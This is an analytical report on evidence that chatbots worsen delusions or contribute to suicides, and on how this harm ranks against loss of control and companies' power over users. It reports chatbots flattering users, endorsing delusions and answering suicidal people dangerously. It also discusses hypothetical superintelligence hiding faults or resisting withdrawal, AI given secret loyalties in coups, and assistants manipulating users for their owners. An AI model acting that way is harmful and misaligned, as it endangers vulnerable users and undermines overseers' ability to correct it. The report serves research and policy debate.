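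People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but those who had tried one used it more often. Of the users at elevated risk, 22% used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of those at low risk, and 18% typically started six or more conversations a day, compared with 9.5%. They also had about three times the odds of seeing a chatbot as a therapist. Depending on the question, between 13% and 31% of the elevated-risk group reported delusion-like experiences involving AI, such as paranoid thoughts about it or using it in ways that reinforced a grandiose belief.

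However, the two groups did not clearly differ in whether their sessions usually lasted more than 30 minutes (13% versus 10%). If long conversations are especially dangerous, we might expect a difference, although a question about usual sessions could miss an occasional night-long one.

The survey collected data only once, so it cannot show whether heavy use raised the risk of psychosis or whether people with frightening experiences turned to chatbots for support. Buck and Maheux say it is unclear whether the overall effect is good or bad. Research on emotional dependence also leaves cause and effect unclear. Diel and colleagues find that problematic chatbot use, with signs of dependence and withdrawal from other people, correlates with mental health symptoms, but loneliness or depression may also make people more attached to a chatbot.

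Following the same people over time can help show whether chatbot use or poor mental health came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as evidence that companion chatbots can displace human company.

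The associations were small. Zhang and colleagues measured them in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. For interaction intensity, the calculation is roughly:

−0.17 (engagement and time with people) × 0.14 (time with people and well-being) ≈ −0.02

People who were one standard deviation more engaged had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a difference that would be hard to notice in any individual. Engagement at the start of the study had no significant direct association with well-being a year later.

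The direction of cause and effect is also less certain than the year-long design might suggest. The researchers measured engagement, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so becoming unhappy might have led people to see less of their friends and use chatbots more. About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for such differences but acknowledge that unmeasured differences could still bias the results. All the participants already used Character.AI at the start, so the study cannot compare users with people who never used it.

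### What randomised trials show

A randomised trial deals with reverse causation by assigning people to conditions at random. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the condition probably caused the difference. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) finds relatively little research of any kind that estimates the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health.

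In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a four-week trial that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice. They used established measures of loneliness and human contact. As Ruan and colleagues note, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can show whether one way of using a chatbot is better than another, but not whether people would be better off without one.

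A 21-day trial with 183 people found no overall effect. This is mildly reassuring, but a trial this size can easily miss a small effect. If the researchers split participants into two equal groups, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

The largest of these trials tested sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) divided 1,364 people into four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. One group's chatbot agreed with them, another's was neutral, and the third's challenged them. The fourth group had no chatbot. The team included Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who led the earlier experiments on quarrels.

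After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. People with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others, but they became nearly as willing to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, and felt almost as well understood by it.

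The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it heavily. The chatbot also kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas many commercial chatbots do, which might make their effect stronger. Although the study included a group with no chatbot, its main comparisons, as Ruan and colleagues point out, are between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. These comparisons show an effect of sycophancy but provide little evidence about whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

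None of these trials was large enough to detect a rare but severe harm. If a chatbot triggered psychosis in one of every 10,000 users, a trial with 1,364 people would most likely include no cases, but 90,000 people would be affected among 900 million users. Small average effects on well-being are therefore compatible with severe harm to a small share of users.

### Evidence of benefit

The alternative to a chatbot is often no help. According to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of them received no mental health care. Cachia and colleagues cite a national survey in which 76% of US students said they needed help with emotional or mental health problems, but only 38% had received support from a health professional in the past year.

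The best evidence of benefit concerns loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, including De Freitas's own, in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to benefit because they felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up, so chatbots may relieve loneliness temporarily without reducing it in the long run.

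De Freitas also describes a trial in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The participants paired with humans had briefly met their partners face to face, which may have given them an advantage.

Cachia and colleagues tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot talks briefly with users about their mood and suggests activities, many of which involve other people. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waiting list. Over six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings, less loneliness and more resilience than the others. By the end, the difference in positive feelings was about a third of a standard deviation, larger than the harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found from sycophancy. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

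The students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part or from expecting to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it. Most people in distress who use a chatbot use a general-purpose one, not an app that psychologists designed to send them back to their friends. The trial shows that a chatbot can be part of something helpful, but not that ChatGPT or Character.AI helps in the same way.

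Evidence that chatbots prevent suicide is much weaker. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them killing themselves. If this is the survey of 1,006 students that The New York Times mentioned, the figure represents about 30 people. Their accounts are as hard to check as those of bereaved families, and people who died could not answer the survey.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

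Sceptics can accept that the chat logs are genuine and still doubt that chatbots cause much illness. One reason is that heavy use may be an early symptom of mania or paranoia rather than a cause, like the showers that Karthik Sarma's patient takes. The survey by Buck and Maheux fits this explanation as well as it fits the view that heavy use causes illness.

Reverse causation is a strong objection to the claim that chatbots start psychosis. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that they make it worse, because that claim already assumes that some people were ill when they started using chatbots. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that sycophantic replies can make healthy people more certain that they are right. The same is probably true of people with developing delusions, although nobody has tested it on them.

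Another argument, from *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, is historical. People with psychosis have built new technologies into their delusions for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it fit this pattern.

Earlier cases involving radio and television show that a new technology can change what delusions are about without making them more common. But radio and television don't respond to what a person says, so those cases can't show whether chatbots make delusions more common or harder to treat.

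Sceptics also point out that once newspapers had named the phenomenon, relatives knew what to report, doctors what to record and lawyers what to look for. This publicity could have sharply increased the number of reports while the number of injuries stayed the same, which is a good reason to distrust any trend in the case counts, including the apparent rise after GPT-4o. But publicity does not explain what the chatbots wrote, and some of the reports may describe real cases that doctors would previously have missed.

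### Grading the three claims

**Worsening delusions.** Chatbots probably worsen delusions in some people. The evidence is moderate and comes from sources with different weaknesses: chat logs in which chatbots endorse delusions, patients whose doctors read the transcripts, hospital records from two countries, and experiments on sycophancy in healthy people. Most of the Vanderbilt cases also involve worsening delusions. The mechanism is simple, since a chatbot only has to agree with the delusion, and doctors already regard that as bad practice. No study has compared similar patients with and without a chatbot, so the size of the effect is unknown.

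**Starting psychosis.** The evidence that chatbots cause first episodes of psychosis is weak. A first episode during heavy chatbot use may have another cause, and in most of the Vanderbilt cases the raters thought the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing condition. Of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected, 44.9% described a suspected new mental illness, but these were reports from users and relatives, without medical examinations. The well-documented patients had other risk factors, such as drugs or lack of sleep. A chatbot could still have triggered the illness in some of them, as a week without sleep can. Chatbots could also cause psychosis in people with no known vulnerability, but this is unproven.

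The transcripts are strong evidence that chatbots have sometimes responded dangerously to suicidal people, and in a case like Raine's it is plausible that a different response would have changed the outcome. There is almost no evidence on whether chatbots raise or lower suicide rates. The trials measured loneliness, social satisfaction and mood in general samples, and the Danish study found only six patients whose main problem was suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Chatbots could be contributing to some deaths and preventing others, and we cannot tell from the available data which number is larger.

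## How does the public debate rank these harms against other AI risks?

Nobody knows how many people chatbots harm, so people can rank these harms very differently. Some see them as an early sign of a much larger danger. Others see a product-safety failure, a rare misfortune that the press exaggerates, or a present harm that AI companies neglect while they prepare for catastrophes. These views mostly rest on the same few cases.

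### An early sign of loss of control

Nate Soares, president of the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at every intellectual task, would wipe out humanity. In September 2025, Soares presented Adam Raine's death as a warning of this, as Milmo (2025) reports in *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*. He said ChatGPT's makers had not intended it to behave as it did with Raine, a teenager, and that the case showed "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" with smarter AIs.

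Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025) reports Soares's argument that developers never get exactly the behaviour they asked for, and that small errors matter more as AI becomes more capable. He therefore wants a global ban on progress towards superintelligence, possibly modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. He could not guarantee that even a year was left, but would not be shocked if there were 12.

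His starting point is fairly sound. OpenAI has admitted that some safeguards did not work as intended with Raine, and it did not intend its April 2025 update to make GPT-4o so sycophantic. Companies have an interest in describing their failures as accidents, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI wanted users to harm themselves.

The argument is much weaker when extended to superintelligence. OpenAI did not lose control of GPT-4o, since it began restoring the earlier version within days. It is also unclear whether the errors grow with capability. In the DelusionEval tests, newer models sometimes endorsed delusions less often than older ones and sometimes more often.

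A defender of Soares might reply that OpenAI could fix GPT-4o only because it was a fairly weak system. A superintelligence might hide its faults or stop anyone from withdrawing it, so its makers might not get a second chance. The argument is coherent, but Raine's chats cannot test its assumptions about superintelligence. Nothing in the public record of his case suggests that ChatGPT hid anything from its makers or resisted correction.

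A rival explanation is that commercial choices were to blame. The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever their son expressed, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) similarly argues that companies design chatbots to keep users engaged, so the chatbots tend to validate what vulnerable people tell them. It also blames a lack of mental health professionals in chatbot development. If this explanation is right, OpenAI controlled its product well enough but designed it for the wrong purpose.

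The two explanations are compatible. A company can decide to reward replies that users like without intending what its chatbot then tells a suicidal teenager. OpenAI described something close to this in its account of the GPT-4o update.

The explanations differ more on the remedy. If commercial choices are the main cause, laws and lawsuits that change those choices should reduce the harm. If developers don't know how to control their models, stronger incentives will help less. The DelusionEval results partly support both explanations. The companies build broadly similar technology, yet their models differed widely in how often they endorsed delusions, so the companies' choices probably matter a great deal. But even the best model often failed to discourage self-harm, so those choices don't explain the whole problem.

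Raine's death is weak evidence about superintelligence, because an ordinary product failure would have produced much the same transcript whether or not Soares is right about future AI.

### A defective product and a danger to children

The families' lawyers treat chatbots as unsafe products. On this view, a company must make what it sells to the public reasonably safe, and a court can decide whether it did so without a theory of superintelligence or a complete account of psychosis. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard reaches a similar practical conclusion, since he considers stricter safety requirements as urgent as research.

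Much of this argument concerns children. The NYU Stern Center cites a finding by Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, that 72% of US teenagers have tried AI companions and 52% use them regularly. Because so many young people use them, the Center considers a chatbot's personality a matter of public health as well as product design.

The best reply is that a defect matters only if it causes an injury, and the evidence is weakest on causation. Østergaard's position partly avoids this problem, because a regulator can require a precaution without proving that its absence killed a particular person.

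A focus on children also leaves out many known cases. Sophie Rottenberg, Jonathan Gavalas and Stein-Erik Soelberg were all adults. Age checks and parental controls would not have helped them, although better replies from the chatbots might have.

People also disagree about who should protect children. In Third Way's *Proceed with Caution*, a survey of US voters, 52% thought parents should be mainly responsible for keeping children safe online, while 37% thought the government should set basic standards. Fathers favoured parental responsibility by a wide margin, but mothers were almost evenly divided. Yet 83% of voters supported safety standards for chatbots that children use, evidently including many who thought parents should be mainly responsible.

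### A rare harm that publicity exaggerates

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, says *AI psychosis* "has affected very few people as far as anyone knows". It contrasts the troubling cases with millions of helpful conversations, and mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia, a tiny number for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the report on the woman looking for her dead brother, also considers such cases rare, and says they are more likely in people with existing mental health problems. But he says there is also evidence of trouble in people with no such history, typically after hours of use that replace sleep and human company.

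Pierre's view is a clinical judgement, not a measured rate. The complaints are an even poorer guide to the rate, because few people in a psychotic episode would think to complain to a trade regulator. The qualification "as far as anyone knows" is therefore important.

Even if the harm is rare, it could deserve attention. Regulators sometimes restrict a medicine because of a rare side effect, if that effect is severe and patients have a safer alternative. This comparison fits chatbots fairly well because some models already respond to delusions much more safely than others. Rarity is a better argument against restrictions that would take chatbots away from everyone, including people they help.

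### A present harm that AI companies neglect

The complaint that people focus on imaginary disasters while ignoring real injuries predates most of the chatbot cases. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called serious discussion of actual risks constructive, but said that "fearmongering" about human extinction was not. Applied to mental health, the complaint is that AI companies guard carefully against bioweapons while releasing chatbots that encourage delusions.

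Companies' safety frameworks give this charge some support. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A framework typically names dangerous capabilities and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain threshold. Several companies added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

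Capability thresholds suit dangers that grow with a model's abilities. But a chatbot can agree with a delusion without any new ability, and GPT-4o became more dangerous to some users because its manner changed. A capability threshold could easily miss such a change, even if the company applied it conscientiously. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, however, and they are only part of companies' safety work.

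OpenAI has consulted clinicians, estimated how many users show signs of distress and published tests of long conversations about suicide. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. "Neglect" is therefore too strong a word for its recent work, though it fits the period before April 2025, when OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Much of the later work became public only after the Raines sued the company.

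The companies also seem to apply different standards of proof. They acted on bioweapons because they could not rule out a danger. By the same standard, they would test how every model replies to delusional users without waiting for proof that chatbots cause psychosis. Defenders of the difference usually argue that weaker evidence is enough for bioweapons because a single biological attack could kill a vast number of people. That is a good reason to spend more on preventing bioweapons, but it does not justify skipping a fairly cheap test for sycophancy.

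### Where the *International AI Safety Report* places these harms

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from the widespread use of AI across society. They class loss of control as a malfunction and put the mental health harms among the systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy that also covers declining critical thinking, over-reliance on AI and emotional dependence on chatbots. They define autonomy as a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them.

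This classification does not rank the risks, but it affects how readers see them. Soares and the families' lawyers both treat ChatGPT's replies to Raine as a fault in the system, which would make them a malfunction. Classing the harms as risks to autonomy shifts the emphasis to how prolonged use affects a person's judgement. That category fits delusions and emotional dependence fairly well, but it fits suicide less well because the main loss in a death is not autonomy.

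It also affects which remedies seem relevant. For risks to autonomy, the report discusses teaching people to use AI well, holding them accountable for decisions and checking whether employees rely on AI too much. These measures could help an office worker who trusts a chatbot's figures, but they offer little to someone in a suicidal crisis, for whom what matters is how the chatbot replies and whether another person finds out.

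Bengio and colleagues found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue", but thought chatbots might amplify delusions in vulnerable people. They reviewed evidence from before December 2025, so they did not consider the Vanderbilt records or the study of 19 people's chat logs. This newer evidence strengthens the case that chatbots worsen delusions, but caution is still warranted about whether they start an illness.

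The report judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. AI has advanced a lot since then, so that judgement may have become outdated faster than the report's assessment of mental health harms. When the report was written, there were real patients with mental health problems, but it was uncertain whether chatbots had caused them. Loss of control was a possible catastrophe that existing systems could not yet cause.

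### Do stories about catastrophe distract people?

The *Nature* editorial assumed that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

The researchers randomly assigned people to read either five news headlines with short opening texts or no headlines. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. People then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes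 were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

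This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not distract readers from present harms. It applies less directly to chatbot-linked deaths, because the immediate harms in the study were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The published analysis also leaves open whether stories about teenage suicides make people worry less about catastrophe.

Readers can worry about two risks at once more easily than institutions can work on both. A legislature has limited time and a company has a limited number of safety researchers, so the risks could compete for these resources even if readers worry about both. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or". The experiments support him on readers' attention, but they did not test how anyone divides money or time.

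### What the polls of 2026 show

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fifty-two percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The poll followed public warnings about "rogue" agents, which may have raised the figures.

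Another poll that month, from the research centre AP-NORC, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The priorities in the published results also include innovation, the environment and competition with other countries, but not mental health.

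Many polls cover only one kind of danger. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When asked to choose, 78% preferred compulsory safeguards and 8% preferred no regulation. The institute described these safeguards as protection against bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so the result doesn't show how voters would rank chatbot-linked harms.

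*AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, did cover both. Respondents read pairs of opposing statements and chose the one in each pair that they agreed with more.

| What the more popular statement called for | Chose it | Chose the opposing statement | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI, with a dependable off switch | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Protection of human relationships, and of children from manipulative systems | 73% | 15% | 11% |
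| No monopolies or concentration of control in a few hands | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| A combined statement covering all of these | 80% | 10% | 10% |

On a separate question, 69% favored prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it.

The first three rows differ too little to rank, especially with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Voters also judged each pair of statements separately, so they never had to choose between protecting children and keeping control of AI. The wording also favored the popular side. In one pair, the popular statement mentioned family, friends and faith, while the opposing argument was that strict limits on "attachment" would block useful tools. The safest conclusion is that most voters are willing to support action on all these problems when they don't have to give up anything else.

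Discussions that people start themselves avoid the influence of a pollster's wording but have other biases. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers, by their main theme. Addiction and dependency accounted for 14.9% of the posts, existential and related risks for 12.3%, and mental health harms for 4.7%. Given the forums' topics, these shares depend heavily on how many posts came from each. The emotions in the posts are more informative. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk, while the more common posts about dependency described a struggle to control one's own use.

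### The argument over slowing AI

Chatbot-linked harms have played little part in the main argument among AI companies and their critics in late 2026, which is about how fast to build more powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive uses cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as examples to make his case. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models.

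Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks such steps are far from enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible and an international agreement to slow down. He and Anthropic differ mainly over whether a pause is desirable and how much depends on cooperation with China.

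Neither a six-week delay nor a longer pause would change the chatbots already in use. Halting work on GPT-4o's successors, for example, would not have made GPT-4o safer and could have delayed safer replacements such as GPT-5.4. Conversely, making today's chatbots less sycophantic would do little to stop someone from using a future model to build a weapon.

Both agendas call for outside scrutiny. Evaluators with access to OpenAI's data could check its estimates of how many users are in distress. Auditors could test a chatbot's replies to delusions as well as its knowledge of biology. Whether they did would depend on how a law defined risk, and a definition limited to catastrophes would exclude mental health harms.

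### Child safety in the fight over AI law

Child safety is politically useful because it unites voters who disagree about much else. One dispute in US politics is whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Inside Telecom's *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows* describes a survey that asked voters to choose between stopping state regulation and protecting children from harm by chatbots. Child protection was the choice of 90% of voters, including 95% of Kamala Harris voters and 89% of Donald Trump voters.

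The result is useful to opponents of such a law, but the choice was artificial because Congress could both override state laws and set strict national rules for children's chatbots, or do neither. The survey shows how strongly people feel about children's safety, but it is much weaker evidence of their views on how Congress and the states should divide power.

Some campaigners who fear human extinction also have a reason to talk about more immediate harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warning people directly about existential risk may not be the best way to mobilise them, partly for psychological reasons. It also argues that prominent warnings had done little to increase public interest in regulation. The high levels of concern in the 2026 polls cast some doubt on this, although expressing worry to a pollster takes much less effort than campaigning. Using a child's death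 to win support for limits on superintelligence could backfire if those limits did nothing for children who use chatbots.

Political strategists have tested which messages about AI worry voters. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports on a July survey in closely fought congressional districts, where people worried most about messages on harms to children, harms to health, and rising prices. In the same survey, 65% agreed that AI chief executives belong to "a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics. That statement presents harm to users as a symptom of the companies' power, so agreement with it doesn't show which of the two worries people more.

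## Why do some see companies' power over users as the larger danger?

Some critics of the AI industry think attention to injured users misses the main problem. *Artificial Power*, by the AI Now Institute, a US research group that challenges large technology companies, criticises a "misplaced focus" on whether one AI system or application is good or bad. The institute would rather ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. Derek Levine, who writes about technology and US-China relations, argues in Asia Times that losing control of AI is a less serious risk than the concentration of informational power in a few companies and states, along with the loss of a shared picture of reality.

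Neither weighs this power directly against suicides or delusions. Anyone who ranks it above them has to build the case from several writers, most of whom offer arguments and forecasts rather than measurements.

### What it means to have power over users

Under the philosopher Seth Lazar's definition in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. She can affect his interests directly, change his options, or influence his beliefs and desires. Her power is greater the more strongly she can affect him (its degree), the more of his life she can affect (its scope) and the more other people she can affect too (its concentration).

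A chatbot may only slightly affect any one decision, but it can influence many parts of a person's life if they ask it about homework, a rash, a quarrel with a sister and an election. Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. Even refusing a request counts, because it removes an option. He thinks the power belongs to the company as long as the company effectively controls the system, and perhaps to the system itself otherwise.

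### The argument and its weak points

The case for ranking this power above the injuries has five premises:

1. A few companies mediate the questions and confidences of more than a billion people.
2. Each company can change its chatbot's behaviour for all its users at once.
3. Users cannot see such a change or contest it.
4. Owners or governments can abuse this power.
5. Its effects reach every user, while acute injuries reach only a few.

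Even if all five are true, the conclusion still depends on the assumption that small effects on very many people can outweigh severe injuries to a few.

The number of users is the easiest part of the argument to establish, since ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions every week. TIME observes that people trust chatbots with deeply personal information even though they distrust the companies that make them.

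It is less clear that these people depend on a few companies. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini in a minute. They can also download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run on their own computers, and no company can secretly change their copy. Lazar also suggests, in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), that capable AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) could let people govern their own dealings with technology if the agents ran locally under the user's control.

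The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* replies that cheaper models do not remove the large companies' advantages. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute says this is because cheap models benefit whoever owns the data centres and the products people already use. Google, for example, can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues in *Open Source* (2026) that open models also leave the large companies' data, infrastructure and distribution networks untouched.

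These replies are stronger as arguments about the industry's power than about power over a particular user. Someone who runs a model at home is unaffected by the company's later changes, whoever owns the data centres. But this protects only people who do it, and most use whichever chatbot is convenient.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is good evidence that a company can change a chatbot for everyone at once. It is also evidence that a company can misjudge the effects of such a change, since OpenAI had not meant to make the model so sycophantic. A company that misjudges its own training may struggle to move users' opinions in a chosen direction. But it may not need precise control for cruder aims, such as favouring a sponsor, because it can simply change the model's instructions. Researchers would need to measure how well such deliberate changes move users' beliefs or behaviour in the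 direction the owner chose.

The same update casts doubt on the claim that users cannot see or contest a change. They noticed the flattery within days, complained, and got the old version back. But praise for almost everything is easy to notice. A slight bias in a chatbot's answers about a tax proposal would be much harder to detect, especially because, as Levine points out, people who ask the same question can get different answers. Newspaper readers can compare copies. Outside researchers can test chatbots, but the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with them comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

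Users who object to a change can leave, though this may become harder. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect an assistant to learn so much about its user over the years that a rival would give noticeably worse service. They cite ChatGPT's ability to refer to all past conversations as an early example. People can also sue, but mainly when they have an injury to show. The Raines can sue over their son's death, but someone whose opinions have shifted slightly would struggle to prove that anything had happened.

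Chatbot companies have reasons not to abuse their power, since customers might leave and employees might talk to the press. A sceptic might add that a water company could poison a city, yet few people worry about it. That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because public authorities set standards for drinking water and somebody tests it. Lazar adds that a company's good intentions can change with its ownership, as he thinks Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 showed. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports Whittaker's warning that AI agents with access to people's messages and calendars create records of entire lives, which both hackers and governments will want.

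The claim about reach invites a blunt answer: a billion small nudges towards a brand of toothpaste do not add up to one dead teenager. That seems right about toothpaste. But Lazar points out that a small influence on each person can matter a great deal when their choices combine into a single result. Suppose that 60 million people vote in an evenly divided election between two candidates, and that a chatbot gets one voter in 200 to switch to its owner's favourite:

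60,000,000 / 200 = 300,000 voters who switch

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the favoured candidate wins by 600,000 votes even though hardly any voter has felt much pressure. The example assumes that the chatbot reaches every voter and that no rival pushes the other way, so it shows how small effects add up, not how large they are in practice. The premise is therefore much stronger for politics than for shopping, where the same small effects mostly shift money.

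### Commercial power, political power and seized power

People who worry about the power of AI companies have at least three different things in mind.

One is **commercial power**, the sale of users' attention and data. At an event in June 2024, Whittaker predicted that AI would cost so much that companies would inevitably try to pay for it by selling personal information, according to Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024). Advertising has been the most visible development since then. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon among the companies that have put adverts into AI products. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test adverts in the free version of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called combining adverts with AI "unsettling", but now promises that the company can do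 it while keeping users' trust. Whittaker was right about the pressure to make money from users but less clearly right about the method, since showing adverts is different from selling data.

Kapoor and colleagues explain why an advert in a conversation might differ from one beside a search result. Today's targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and has little effect on most individuals, but it works across a large population. An assistant that knows someone as well as a close friend does could tailor the timing and wording of an advert to that person, or express mild disapproval of a choice that the company that owns it doesn't want them to make. Kapoor and colleagues call assistants that serve their owners "platform agents" and instead propose "agent advocates", which would run on the user's device or in a private cloud and act only for the user. People expect a human agent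 to represent them, and the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks policymakers to decide whether the law should require the same of AI agents or let them serve the companies that deploy them.

**Political power** is the ability to shape opinion and public decisions. Levine is mainly concerned with this, and adds that foreign actors might tamper with a model or its data to favour their own narratives. In *Digital Domination* (2025), Matthew David Hamilton argues that technology executives can influence elections without having to answer for it. National governments struggle to hold them to account because their companies operate across borders and change products faster than regulators can respond. His examples are social media and digital advertising, though, and a feed that ranks other people's posts works differently from a chatbot that writes its own replies.

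The third worry is that someone could **seize power with AI's help**. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that one person or a very small group could use AI to take over even an established democracy. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters. They could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them, give AI systems secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful systems for themselves. The summary *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators now depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could remove that check.

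People often mention *Gradual Disempowerment* alongside these views, but its argument is different. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, humanity could lose its influence without anyone seizing it. In principle, company owners could lose theirs too. Chatbots are relevant because of their effect on culture. Most people can't easily get unlimited affection and patience from others, but AI can supply both. Each person therefore has good reasons to adopt it, even if people collectively end up with less say over their culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

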